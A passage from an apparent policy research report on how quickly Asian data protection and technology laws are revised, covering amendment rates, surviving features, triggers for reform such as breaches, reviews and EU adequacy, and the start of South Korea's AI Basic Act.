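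The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a law that leaves observation unrevised has the same chance of later revision as the laws that remain. Three of the nine unrevised laws are Philippine, and the Philippine Congress has rarely amended its technology laws, so the later part of the estimate probably makes revision look faster than it is. D'Arrigo and colleagues list a second assumption, that laws entering observation early and late have the same chance of revision. The gap between the laws from before and after 2010 casts doubt on that too.

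The choice of dates also affects the results. Taiwan's figure of 14.8 years is the time between the two promulgation dates in TIPLO's *Personal Data Protection Act (2025-11-11 Amended)* (2026). But the rewritten law did not take effect until 1 October 2012, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, so companies waited just over 17 years for new rules. Counting from the 2010 law instead would lower the median for all 35 laws from 9.0 to 8.6 years.

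None of these alternatives changes the estimate from nine years to two or thirty. The record supports little more precision than "around a decade, with a wide spread."

### Amendment rates in Europe and the United States

The closest comparison comes from Europe. In *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, Brenner and Fazekas (2021) tracked the more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom passed between 2006 and 2012, following each one month by month until its first modification or the end of 2012. They mainly wanted to know whether laws with an official impact assessment, a study of a bill's likely effects, last longer without change. The rate of first modification was 32 to 42 per cent lower for these laws than for others, though governments don't choose at random which bills to assess.

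The European study's largest model covers 2,660 laws and records 591 first modifications over a combined 90,780 months of observation, or nearly 8 per cent of unmodified laws a year. The Asian legislatures made first substantial revisions at about 5 per cent a year over the first seven years of a law's life, the maximum follow-up period in the European study.

Asian laws appear to change more slowly on these figures, but the Asian rate counts only substantial amendments, while Brenner and Fazekas counted large and small modifications together. Counting every amendment would raise the Asian rate. Japan's data protection act, for example, had a consequential amendment in 2009, six years before its first substantial one. The European set also includes laws on every subject, and the British rate was more than twice that of the other three countries. The Asian record is therefore consistent with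 fairly ordinary legislative behaviour, and it gives no sign that technology laws in Asia change unusually fast.

The timing of amendments within a law's life differs more clearly. In all four European countries, the risk of a first modification was highest in the first 20 to 30 months and then dropped steeply. Brenner and Fazekas contrast this with research on the United States, where laws took about ten years to settle. The European pattern is consistent with parliaments correcting mistakes early and then leaving a law alone. The Asian laws show no early peak, perhaps because most small corrections don't qualify as substantial amendments.

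*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines why some significant acts of the US Congress keep their original form while others soon change. It traces much of the difference to political conditions when a law passed, particularly whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress and how far the House and Senate disagreed. Laws written by strong, unified coalitions lasted longer without amendment than laws written by diverse ones. Later political conditions, court rulings and features of the law itself also affected the chance of amendment.

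The European results show the opposite pattern for strong majorities. In most of Brenner and Fazekas's models, each extra percentage point of seats held by the largest governing party when a law was passed was associated with a 4 to 6 per cent higher rate of first modification. This result seems to come mainly from Italy and the United Kingdom, and it disappears in one version of the model. One likely reason for the pattern is that a parliamentary majority, old or new, can usually change a law with one vote, while American opponents of a law face many more obstacles.

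Most Asian governments are more like the European ones in this respect, but single-party control doesn't obviously speed up revision. The seven laws from China and Vietnam, where one party controls the legislature, have a median wait of 9.0 years before their first major revision, the same as the full set. Seven laws are too few to settle the matter, but they are some evidence against the idea that a legislature without an opposition will revise its laws as soon as they need it.

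Maltzman and Shipan argue, in a later project described on the grants database Grantome, that companies hold back from investing in compliance when they expect a law to change soon. Where a parliament amends a law every eighteen months, as South Korea's has with its data protection act, companies have good reason to build systems that are easy to alter, which gives them less reason to oppose the next amendment.

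Long waits also tend to end in larger changes. Law and Whalen, in *Constitutional Amendment Versus Constitutional Replacement*, found that some constitutions change through frequent small adjustments, while others go for long periods with little change and then change drastically. They take this as support for the view that demand for change builds up unless smaller adjustments satisfy it. The Asian statutes fit that view fairly well. Of the 26 revised laws, the five whose first revision was a replacement had a median wait of 14.8 years, compared with 7.3 years for the 21 that were first amended. The most extreme case is Malaysia's computer crime act, which was replaced after 29 years without revision.

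### Why some research finds that policies last a century

Evidence from US state referendums seems to contradict all this. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff compiled a record of more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points, according to the abstract of the resulting paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

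The study relies on close votes because popular policies would probably last longer than unpopular ones regardless of the first vote. But a measure that gets 50.5 per cent has much the same support as one that gets 49.5, and whether it passes is partly luck. Freitas-Groff therefore compared measures that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points, a method called regression discontinuity. If the two groups were alike on polling day, the vote itself probably caused any later difference between them.

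A hundred years after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the measures that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. Many of the failed measures passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, after which the gap more or less stopped narrowing. The hundred-year figure can only come from votes in the early twentieth century, but the 20-year and 40-year results draw on many more cases and show the same pattern.

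Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method on American votes about land conservation. Towns where a proposal narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums, on average, than towns where one narrowly passed. Losing campaigns therefore often try again, but in Freitas-Groff's data these second attempts closed only part of the gap.

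A policy can last a century even if the legislature amends it every few years, so how long a policy stays in force is a different measurement from how long it goes unamended. Freitas-Groff asked whether a policy, or some version of it, was in place. Singapore's Parliament has substantially amended the Computer Misuse Act five times since 1993, but unauthorised access to a computer is still a crime. The act therefore counts as revised after 5.1 years in the Asian estimate, but would count as persisting for 33 years in a study like Freitas-Groff's.

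By the second measure the Asian laws are durable, since all 35 are either still in force or have been replaced by another law on the same subject. This doesn't show that passing them early made a lasting difference, because there is no comparison group of bills that narrowly failed. Most countries without a data protection law have gone on to pass one. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* reports that an average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted such laws since Sweden passed the first national one in 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. If South Korea's parliament had rejected its bill in 2011, the country would very probably have a data protection law by now. An early vote could still have had a lasting effect on the law's content, which neither measure captures.

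There are also reasons to expect technology statutes to persist less than policies decided by American referendums. Freitas-Groff's evidence suggests that policies last because people stop paying attention after the vote. The study found no sign that policies build up their own support, which is the mechanism proposed in the path dependence argument. Policies that later attracted more interest persisted somewhat less, and interest in digital technology has grown greatly since the 1990s. When a policy left more room for bargaining, as with taxes and many acts of Congress, a weaker version often passed after an initial defeat. Fines and exemptions in a technology law are also easy to bargain over.

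### Revisions now matter more than new laws

Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* concludes that, worldwide, revisions of existing data protection laws now matter more than new laws in countries without one. It covers 172 countries, twelve of them with laws new in 2023 or 2024, and is the ninth in a series of global assessments that began in 2011. None of the earlier assessments reached this conclusion, which is a judgement about importance, not a measurement of how long countries take to revise their laws. Revisions matter more partly because each new law adds to the number that can be revised and reduces the number of countries that still need a first one.

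European examples suggest waits about as long as those in Asia. Albania's parliament passed its first data protection law in March 2008 and replaced it in December 2024, according to the think tank CEPA, a gap of 16.8 years that almost matches Hong Kong's. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that the European Commission has proposed major reforms to the GDPR nearly ten years after it passed. Many Asian legislatures borrowed from the GDPR when they last revised their own laws, so reforming it could give them a reason to revise those laws again.

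## Which parts of the first laws survived the amendments?

Comparing successive versions of a law one feature at a time shows how much its design changed, which waiting times don't measure. A legislature can amend a data protection act ten times without changing its basic design, or change most of its important features in a single amendment.

### Six features in six laws

The table covers the six data protection laws that legislatures in East and Southeast Asia have substantially revised. "Kept" means the original rule still stands, with small changes at most. "Modified" means legislators noticeably added to the rule or cut it back, but it is still recognisable. "Replaced" means a different rule took its place. Penalties are the sanctions for breaking the law's main duties, and criminal offences are the kinds of conduct the law makes a crime.

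| Feature | Hong Kong (1995) | Taiwan (1995) | Japan (2003) | Malaysia (2010) | South Korea (2011) | Singapore (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt | Modified | Replaced | Modified | Kept | Modified | Kept |
| Who enforces | Kept | Replaced | Replaced | Kept | Replaced | Kept |
| Legal grounds for using data | Modified | Modified | Modified | Kept | Modified | Modified |
| Penalties | Modified | Modified | Modified | Modified | Modified | Modified |
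| Transfers abroad | Kept | Kept | Replaced | Modified | Modified | Kept |
| Criminal offences | Modified | Modified | Modified | Modified | Modified | Modified |

Legislatures kept nine of these 36 features, modified 22 and replaced five. The laws with the most revisions kept the fewest features. Malaysia and Singapore, with one substantial revision each, kept three features each. Hong Kong kept two, Taiwan one, and Japan and South Korea none. This is partly because each revision is another chance to change something. Still, the pattern is evidence against the idea that a heavily amended law usually keeps its original form.

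Some of the rules counted as modified have changed much less than others. Japan, for example, still generally requires a company to get consent before giving personal data to someone else. PwC notes that Japanese law has no equivalent here of the EU's "legitimate interests" ground, which lets a company act without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. The Diet has instead added specific exceptions, most recently for producing statistics and training AI models.

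### From many ministries to one regulator

Japan's ministries, which had issued dozens of separate guidelines under the 2003 act, lost most of their powers under it in the first substantial revision, in 2015. A single commission took over and has the main responsibility for enforcement, though it can delegate some inspection work to the ministries.

Taiwan's ministries kept their powers much longer. When the legislature rewrote every article in 2010, it left enforcement to local governments and whichever ministry oversaw the industry. It did not provide for a single commission until 2023, almost 28 years after the original law, and the 2025 amendments allow for a gradual handover. The 2010 rewrite stands out in a list of amendments, and it was the main change to who the law covers, but the main change to enforcement came thirteen years later.

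### Transfer rules that companies never had to follow

Section 33 of Hong Kong's ordinance bans sending personal data abroad unless one of six conditions applies. For example, a transfer is allowed if the privacy commissioner has put the destination on an approved list or the person has consented in writing. It is also allowed if the sender reasonably believes the destination has a similar law, or takes careful precautions to ensure that the recipient follows Hong Kong's standards.

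The legislature passed section 33 in 1995, but the government has never brought it into force. Most of the law took effect on 20 December 1996, and section 30, which the government had also held back, followed in August 1997, according to the commencement notes in the Hong Kong Government's *Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* (1995). The Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *LCQ19* records that a legislator asked in 2015 why section 33 had not taken effect after twenty years. The law firm Linklaters reported in June 2026 that there was still no timetable for bringing it into force.

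A later edition of the Hong Kong Government's *Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* shows that the 2012 amendment made only a small change to the wording of section 33, although it repealed section 34 and added a new part on direct marketing after section 35.

Section 33 has never taken effect, so Hong Kong still has no specific limit on data transfers abroad, and companies have had three decades to organise their business around that absence. Slides from the privacy commissioner's office, the PCPD, list digital record-keeping and the globalisation of business as developments that made companies more worried about section 33. If so, each year of delay made the section harder to bring into force, and path dependence preserved a gap in the law.

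Another unused part of the ordinance lets the commissioner require organisations to file returns describing the data they hold. In 2012 the legislature added a power to verify these returns, although no organisation had ever been required to file one. According to Linklaters, the commissioner had put the scheme on hold while the EU reformed its own law, and the EU then dropped its registration requirement. The scheme is still suspended.

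Malaysia's 2010 act let companies send data to any country on a government list, but the government never listed one, so companies relied on other grounds, such as consent. Parliament removed the list in 2024, according to Paulger (2026) in *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers in the APAC Region*. Companies may now decide for themselves whether a country's law is substantially similar to Malaysia's or whether the data will get equivalent protection. Under guidelines from April 2025, they must first carry out an assessment, which is valid for three years.

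Parliament left the other grounds for transfers unchanged. Removing the list clearly changed the text, but it was easy to do because the list was empty and no company relied on it. The new test resembles one of the conditions in section 33 of Hong Kong's 1995 law, which lets the sender judge foreign laws but has never come into force.

Governments seem to find these lists hard to produce. Thailand's regulator can also approve countries, but Paulger reports that it had not done so by July 2026. For Hong Kong, a consultant reviewed 50 jurisdictions and found 35 suitable, according to Tanner De Witt's *Data Transfers*. Of those 35, 31 were in Europe and only two in Asia, so the list would have been of little use to a company sending data to nearby countries.

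### Japan's missing fines

For 23 years, Japan's data protection law had no administrative fines, so a company that stopped a violation when ordered to could keep any money the violation had earned it.

This feature survived three substantial revisions. In 2020 the Diet raised the maximum criminal fine for companies that defy an order at least a hundredfold, but it did not let the commission impose fines itself. The commission had considered administrative fines before that revision and left them for further study.

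The 2026 amendment introduced fines, but only for four categories of violation. These include sharing data without the required consent and misusing data obtained under the new exception for statistics and AI. PwC notes that a cabinet order has yet to settle how the fines will be calculated, and that it is unclear what will count as the reasonable care that protects a company from being fined. For most other violations, the 2003 approach of issuing an order before imposing punishment still applies.

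The first substantial revision of Japan's law came after 12.3 years but did not address fines, so someone who wanted them in 2003 had to wait much longer.

### Governments that exempted themselves

Singapore's 2012 act excludes public agencies from its data protection duties. The 2020 revision extended those duties to private organisations that handle data for an agency, but not to the agencies themselves. Agencies instead follow internal government rules and a 2018 statute on public sector governance, which makes it a crime for officials to misuse data. The government argues that agencies need to share data to provide coordinated services, and that separate rules suit them better. The table lists this exclusion as kept because the change affected only contractors.

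Malaysia's exemption is broader. The 2010 act does not apply to the federal or state governments, and it covers private organisations only in commercial transactions. Parliament kept both limits when it amended the act in 2024. It passed a separate act on data sharing between federal agencies, but that act does not give people the same rights against the government as they have against a company.

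Malaysia's federal government changed hands several times between 2010 and 2024, so the exemption did not depend on one party. Each new government benefited from it, and ministries write most of the bills that could end it. A rule can last this way even if it would be easy to change and most of the public would prefer something else.

### Indonesia's speech offences

Indonesia's Electronic Information and Transactions Law is an e-commerce statute, so it is not in the table. Its speech offences have survived for eighteen years, though they have changed substantially. The 2008 law set a maximum of six years in prison for online insult or defamation. Parliament cut this to four years in 2016 and two in 2024.

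The 2024 amendment also dropped the offence of insult and moved defamation to a new article. The Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 105/PUU-XXII/2024* describes the new article as "in substance, a transformation" of the old one. In April 2025, the court ruled on a petition from an environmental activist and limited the article to accusations against individuals. Government agencies, companies and professions could no longer count as victims, though they could still sue for damages.

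Indonesia removed the defamation and hate speech offences from its 2008 law in January 2026, when its new criminal code took effect. The Government of Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 1 Tahun 2026 tentang Penyesuaian Pidana* (2026) repeals the old articles and replaces references to them with references to the new code. The Indonesian National Police's *President Prabowo Signs Criminal Sentencing Adjustment Law* (2026) states that the purpose is to curb overcriminalisation.

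Defamation is still a crime under the code. The main article on hate speech is now much narrower because a statement must lead to violence against people or property. Its maximum sentence has also fallen from six years to four. Hostility based on religion has its own article, which doesn't require violence. The 2026 law is classed as a consequential amendment in the e-commerce count, but it could make a large difference to someone accused of hate speech.

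According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Importance of Public-Interest Parameters in Setting Limits on Free Expression* (2026), Rudianto, a member of parliament, described a similar move for the false-news offence. He told the judges that deleting a provision had not ended the offence, because the criminal code already covered it.

These offences also mattered in practice. Petitioners in another case before the Constitutional Court of Indonesia cited an Amnesty International count of 758 people who faced criminal proceedings over defamation or hate speech between January 2018 and July 2025. Someone who followed only the 2008 law would think these offences ended in 2026, just as someone who followed only the titles of Bangladesh's statutes would think the law had started over several times.

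### Do penalties change more easily than exemptions?

All six legislatures in the table changed their penalties and criminal offences, and four changed who is exempt. Japan, Singapore and Malaysia also made breach reporting compulsory, and Taiwan added a duty to report breaches to its new commission. Hong Kong is the exception. Linklaters reports that, as of June 2026, companies there still had no legal duty to tell the regulator about a breach, although the commissioner received 246 notifications in 2025, most or all of them voluntary.

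This fits the compliance-cost argument, since a legislature can add a reporting duty or raise a fine without making companies rebuild their systems. But the coding exaggerates the contrast, because any noticeable increase in a fine counts as a modification, whereas a change in scope usually has to be larger to count. Some penalties barely changed. In Hong Kong, the maximum fine for a first failure to obey an enforcement notice is 50,000 Hong Kong dollars (about 6,400 US dollars), as it was under the original ordinance.

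Some of the largest changes to these laws were changes in scope. Taiwan extended its law from a few industries to all organisations, and Japan ended its exemption for small businesses. Both changes put new duties on a very large number of companies, so they should have been difficult to make if compliance costs were the main obstacle to amendment.

Hong Kong, by contrast, has added nine exemptions to its ordinance, including ones for emergencies and for checks before a company merger, and kept all the original ones. So exemptions in general are not especially hard to change. The exemptions that stayed nearly intact, in Singapore and Malaysia, protect the governments that propose the amendments.

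### Lock-in or continuing agreement?

A rule may last because it is hard to change or because the people who could change it still want it. The amendment record looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about what those people would choose if the old law were not already in place.

All six of the first data protection laws passed since 2019 in the earlier comparison provide for administrative fines, and their drafters had no older act to preserve. Vietnam's fines reach 5 per cent of revenue for some violations, according to Paulger, and Brunei's 2025 law allows up to 10 per cent of a large organisation's local turnover. Most drafters starting afresh would now include fines, so Japan's long delay looks more like the result of an early choice than a preference that drafters generally share.

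That comparison has a weakness, because new laws copy each other and Japan might have disagreed with them. But the Diet introduced surcharges for price-fixing in 1977 and for some securities violations in the 2000s, so it had no general objection to them. This is reasonable evidence that the original choice was hard to reverse once made, though business groups opposed surcharges for data protection and could have kept them out of a new law as well.

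The exemptions for government in Singapore and Malaysia probably reflect continuing support within government more than the difficulty of reversing an old decision, since some governments still choose broad exemptions when they write a law from scratch. India's 2023 act lets the government exempt state bodies on grounds such as security and public order, even though its drafters had no earlier general act to preserve. Other recent laws, such as Indonesia's, cover public bodies.

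Indonesian legislators were writing almost from scratch when they drafted the new criminal code passed in December 2022, and they included defamation and hate speech in it. The difficulty of amending the 2008 law does not easily explain that choice. Defamation was also a crime long before the internet, and the 2008 offence relied on the older code's definition. Even the activist who petitioned the Constitutional Court asked it to set clearer limits on the defamation offence, not to abolish it. Many Indonesians objected to how the police used these offences, but legislators seem to have wanted to keep some version of them.

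Failed attempts at reform are more direct evidence of lock-in, especially if the government wanted the change. South Korea's certificate system is the best example so far, because officials accepted the case for alternatives years before the certificates lost their privileged status. Malaysia's exemption would be comparable if the cabinet had proposed extending the law to the government and the proposal had failed because ministries could not afford to adapt their systems. If ministers never proposed this, continued agreement with the exemption would better explain its survival.

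Section 33 is harder to classify. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Section 33 of the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* (2017) shows that the government was still studying the effects on business more than twenty years after the section passed, which suggests cost was a serious concern. But the PCPD slides list rules that already protect data sent abroad, including limits on using it for new purposes and liability for what overseas agents do, so officials may have thought the section would add little.

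Data on how many companies use the commissioner's recommended contract clauses for transfers, first published in 2014 and updated in 2022, could help settle this. If most companies already use them, bringing section 33 into force would cost them fairly little, and the delay would point to a lack of demand. If few do, the transition would be expensive, and lock-in would be a more likely explanation for the delay.

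## What causes these laws to be reopened?

Scandals, scheduled reviews, foreign standards and domestic political crises have put Asian data protection laws back on legislatures' agendas. Each has led to at least one large amendment, but other Asian laws did not change after similar scandals and standards.

### Korea's data breaches

In April 2025 SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, disclosed a cyberattack that had exposed the data of about half the country's population. In August the Personal Information Protection Commission fined it 134.8 billion won (97 million US dollars) for poor security and late reporting, according to Claims Journal's *Korea’s Cyber Regulator Slaps Hefty Fine on SK Telecom* (2025). The fine was less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue, although the law already allowed up to 3 per cent.

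According to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Commission*, the reform plan the commission announced on 11 September would make chief executives ultimately responsible for protecting personal data. Companies would have to warn everyone whose data might have leaked, not only those whose data definitely had. The commission listed punitive fines only as something to consider in the "medium to long term". It expected to send a bill with the main measures to the National Assembly in the first half of 2026.

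Then a second company, the online retailer Coupang, had an even larger leak. On 30 November, a member of the Assembly's legislation committee held an urgent press conference about the 33.7 million leaked customer records (Yang, 2025, *Seo Young-kyo*). Within two weeks, members of both main parties had introduced bills with heavier fines for repeated or serious violations. One of these bills, from 9 December, gave the SK Telecom, Lotte Card and Coupang breaches as its reason, according to Shin & Kim (2025), a law firm's weekly digest of new bills.

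The responsible committee approved a combined text on 17 December with support from both parties, according to Asia Business Daily's *Up to 10% of Total Revenue in Fines for Personal Data Leaks* (2025). The Assembly passed it on 12 February 2026, less than eleven weeks after the Coupang leak became public. Digital Policy Alert's *National Assembly adopted Bill amending Personal Information Protection Act* records that the final act merged fourteen bills.

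Much of the act came from the September plan. The Financial News' *From September, punitive fines of up to 10% of revenue* (2026) lists both the chief executive's responsibility and the duty to warn people about possible leaks. The higher ceiling on fines covers repeated and very large violations, as well as breaches that happen because a company ignored an order to correct a problem. Some amendment was probably coming in 2026 anyway, but the Coupang leak seems to have brought it forward and turned punitive fines from a long-term idea into law within five months.

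The scandal also weakened business opposition to fines. In 2021, the government proposed basing fines on a company's total sales, and eleven industry bodies objected, according to Sung's *National Assembly's Personal Information Protection Act Amendment Bill*. The Assembly did not pass the change until 2023, and the final version let companies exclude revenue unrelated to the violation. After the Coupang scandal, the Assembly more than tripled the maximum percentage in a single winter.

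Business opposition may still have kept one proposal out. The bill of 9 December would have let groups sue for damages on behalf of people whose data had leaked, but the subcommittee dropped this provision. In Open Net Korea's *The National Assembly’s National Policy Committee Must Include Compensation* (2025), eight civil society groups blamed deference to corporate interests and argued that victims receive nothing from fines, however large.

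In June 2026, the commission fined Coupang 625 billion won for the leak and for collecting data illegally. The new ceiling did not apply because it took effect three months later. Reuters' *South Korea fines Coupang $409m in country's largest data breach penalty* (2026) calculates that the fine was 1.4 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue.

Korean bills can move much more slowly when no scandal prompts them. The act of August 2026 that allows some reuse of personal data for AI development combined two bills, one from each main party. The first dated from January 2025, according to Shin & Kim, so it took almost nineteen months to become law, compared with about nine weeks for the bill of 9 December.

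### Japan's three-year reviews

A review clause requires the government to re-examine a law after a set time. The Diet included one in both its 2015 and 2020 revisions of Japan's data protection law. Kudo, Konno and Inukai (2026) explain in *Japan Trends and Developments* that the clause is meant to keep the rules up to date with technology. It requires a review every three years after a revision takes effect, but the government only has to propose changes if it finds them necessary.

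| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Previous revision took full effect | 30 May 2017 | 1 April 2022 |
| Three years were up | 30 May 2020 | 1 April 2025 |
| Review began | Early 2019 | November 2023 |
| Diet passed the resulting bill | 5 June 2020 | 10 July 2026 |
| Gap between the three-year point and passage | 6 days | 15 months |

The three-year clause has therefore produced revisions about five and six years apart, compared with 12.3 years before the first substantial revision. However, the 2015 revision also created a commission whose staff could carry out the reviews, which may explain part of the faster pace. The 2021 merger of the public-sector statutes into the main act did not result from the clause; it was part of a separate package on digital government.

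The second review took about 32 months from start to passage, almost twice as long as the first. The commission published its directions for reform in January 2025 and a further paper on the main issues in March, but did not settle on a final policy until January 2026. The most disputed proposals were administrative fines and lawsuits by consumer organisations.

Katsuya Uga, a specialist in information law, says in a BUSINESS LAWYERS interview, *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), that opposition from business narrowed the fines and removed the lawsuits from the bill. Kudo and colleagues give a more neutral explanation, that the lawsuits were postponed because they needed further coordination with Japan's existing system of consumer litigation. Both could be true, since a technical problem is also a convenient reason to delay something that powerful groups dislike.

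Uga thinks the companies' fear of a surge in lawsuits was unfounded. Consumer organisations in Japan bring only about five injunction cases a year under a similar system, and about one case a year to establish liability to a group of consumers. Companies also predicted a surge in 2015, when the Diet gave individuals a clearer right to sue over their data, but it didn't happen. Uga adds that the commission has only about 240 staff and needs help with enforcement.

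The review did fix another weakness. The commission could previously order a company to stop a violation only if it had ignored a recommendation and serious harm was imminent. The commission could also issue a faster emergency order, but had done so once in about twenty years. The 2026 act lowers the threshold for both kinds of order.

A review clause brings a law back for discussion, but any amendment still needs a majority. Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law* (2026) reports that the lower house passed Japan's bill on 26 May over the opposition of two parties. Four parties voted against it in the upper house, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). Some opposition parties wanted to exclude medical histories and criminal records from the new exception for AI development, but the government kept them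 in. A scheduled review can loosen a law as easily as tighten it, and people who want looser rules also know when it is due.

### The attraction of EU approval

The European Union restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. Data can flow freely to a country if the EU issues an adequacy decision, which is a finding that the country protects personal data well enough. This saves companies a good deal of legal work. In 2017 the European Commission named Japan and South Korea as its priorities in Asia for these decisions.

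An independent regulator is one of the EU's main requirements for recognizing a country's data protection as adequate, and Korea fell short until the National Assembly strengthened the country's data protection commission in January 2020. The EU adopted its adequacy decision for Korea on 17 December 2021. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *The Shape of Things to Come* that the commission's new powers played an important part in that decision.

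Korea also had motives besides EU approval. While the bill was in the Assembly, officials presented it as one of several laws to promote the data economy (Financial Services Commission, *Revision Bill on Credit Information Act Moves Ahead at National Assembly*, 2019). The same act contained the new rules on pseudonymised data, which many companies wanted. Including these rules probably made the act easier to pass, because they benefited companies that might have resisted a stronger regulator.

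The EU then asked for more safeguards, including clearer notices to Europeans and tighter limits on passing their data to third countries. The Korean commission added these through its own rules, without another vote in the Assembly.

Japan did much the same. Its 2015 revision had already created an independent commission. In 2018 the commission closed the remaining gaps between Japanese and EU law with supplementary rules that apply only to data from the EU. For example, the rules treat a European's sexual orientation and trade union membership as sensitive data, which Japan's act did not. The EU adopted its decision in January 2019. EU pressure therefore helped change the regulator in both countries, but the EU's later, more detailed demands led to subordinate rules, which a count of amendments leaves out.

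EU standards have also spread to countries without an adequacy decision. In early 2022 Morrison Foerster counted twenty Asia-Pacific jurisdictions with privacy laws and found that more than a quarter had recently added EU-style rules, such as rapid breach notification, or were about to. This is weaker evidence that the EU caused the amendments, since a legislature that has reopened its law for another reason may copy EU rules because they are the best-known model.

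### Hong Kong after the 2019 protests

During the protests that began in Hong Kong in June 2019, people on both sides published the names, addresses and family details of their opponents. Police officers and their families were among the main targets. The privacy commissioner's office dealt with more than 5,000 cases over the next two years.

The existing offence was hard to use because it covered personal data that someone had obtained from an organisation and disclosed without that organisation's consent. Prosecutors therefore had to show where the data came from, which was often impossible when a post had passed through several anonymous accounts.

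In January 2020 the government gave legislators a paper with six possible changes to the ordinance. One dealt with doxxing, and another would have required organisations to report data breaches. The bill that the government introduced in July 2021 covered only doxxing, and the legislature passed it on 29 September. Almost all the opposition members had resigned in November 2020, so the bill met little resistance in the chamber.

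In June 2021 an industry group whose members included Google, Facebook and Twitter warned that the companies might stop offering services in Hong Kong if their local staff could be prosecuted over what users posted. The government went ahead with the amendment.

### Reforms that failed or stalled

Business concerns had more influence on breach notification. Kong reports in *Hong Kong plans to revive privacy law* that the Hong Kong government put that reform on hold in 2024 because it might harm the local business environment. Erick Tsang, then the minister responsible, told legislators that small and medium-sized companies were worried about higher penalties in a weak economy, according to The Standard. He said this even though reported breaches had risen from around 100 a year to 217.

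In 2026 the privacy commissioner, Ada Chung, revived the plan and hoped to consult the legislature that year. Her office was considering administrative fines and compulsory breach notification, which the government had proposed six years earlier. The changes might be introduced in stages.

The same government had pushed through the doxxing law over the objections of foreign platforms, which were much larger than the local firms that objected to breach notification. But the more important difference is probably that the government badly wanted the doxxing law, which protected its police officers, and had no comparable reason to hurry with breach notification.

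In the Philippines, the House of Representatives passed House Bill 9651, which would have amended the Data Privacy Act, on 26 August 2021. Digital Policy Alert lists no later step. The Senate did not pass the bill before that Congress ended in June 2022, so it lapsed. No successor had become law by the end of 2025.

*An Act Strengthening the Regulatory Framework on Data Privacy Protection*, a bill by Yap, Romero and colleagues, would have added biometric data to the list of sensitive information and redefined which foreign companies the existing act covers. It would also have given the National Privacy Commission explicit power to impose fines and to punish people who defied its orders. The bill's title included the phrase "Aligning with international standards", so the outside influence that helped change the Korean law was also present in the Philippines.

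The commission issued its circular on administrative fines in August 2022, about two months after the bill lapsed. The circular dealt with one of the main reasons for amending the act and may have reduced the pressure on Congress to try again. If so, subordinate rules can help keep an old statute in place by making its faults more tolerable.

A big scandal does not always get a law changed. In 2016 hackers leaked the records of about 55 million Philippine voters, but Congress did not amend the data privacy act. In October 2018 the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific disclosed a breach affecting 9.4 million passengers, seven months after it first noticed suspicious activity. A legal duty to report breaches would have addressed that kind of delay, but Hong Kong still had none in mid-2026. The successful cases in this section were all chosen because they ended in a new law, so looking only at them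 would make scandals seem more likely to change laws than they are.

Korea, by contrast, has acted after more than one scandal. In January 2014 it emerged that a contractor had stolen the data of about 20 million credit card customers. By March the Assembly had required organisations to encrypt national identity numbers, and in July 2015 it made compensation easier to claim. Four breaches are too few to show how often a breach leads to an amendment, but the two that were followed by amendments were both in Korea, which often amends this law anyway. Scandals may affect when an active legislature amends a law more than they prompt amendments from a legislature that seldom makes them.

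### Which causes can people prepare for?

Scheduled reviews are the easiest to prepare for because their dates are known years ahead. In Japan, supporters of group lawsuits and the companies that opposed them could both have worked out in 2022 roughly when the commission would ask for proposals. This may be why the reviews have produced negotiated compromises.

Court rulings can also set a deadline for amending a law. In August 2022, Taiwan's Constitutional Court gave the authorities three years to establish independent oversight of personal data. The legislature did so through amendments in 2023 and November 2025, the second of which was promulgated three months after the deadline. The government's explanation of the 2023 amendment cites the ruling and recent leaks from companies.

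Adequacy talks give less precise warning, but they last for years and the EU's main demands are public. It was clear well before 2020 that Korea would need a stronger regulator, though nobody could say when the Assembly would vote.

The timing of scandals and political crises is unpredictable, but large data breaches are common enough that another is very likely. The Korean case suggests that having proposals ready helps legislators act quickly when one occurs. Within seventeen days of the Coupang press conference, a committee had approved a text that included measures the regulator had announced in September. Legislators probably could not have designed a new system of corporate responsibility in that time.

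Having a proposal ready is not enough if it addresses the wrong problem. Hong Kong's plan for breach notification was in the same government paper as its plan on doxxing, but the 2019 crisis was about people publishing each other's addresses, not companies losing data. Even a proposal that fits the problem can fail. Group damages would have directly addressed the complaints of Coupang's customers, and one of the main bills included them, but legislators left them out. Japan dropped its own version of group lawsuits from a scheduled review in the same year, so neither a scandal nor a timetable was enough to get that reform through.

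## What has happened to Asia's first AI laws so far?

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, Asia's first broad national law on AI, on 26 December 2024. The Assembly first amended it on 30 December 2025, about three weeks before it took effect. None of the 35 older technology laws changed so soon. The earliest first substantial revision among them, to Japan's Basic Act on Cybersecurity, came after 1.4 years.

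### What the Korean act requires

South Korea's National Assembly combined 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* sorts the act's duties into three groups. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and label generated material that people could mistake for real. Developers of the most powerful models must take safety measures. The heaviest duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in one of 11 areas, such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Linklaters' *Five Things to Know* (2026) lists risk management, safety records and human supervision among those duties.

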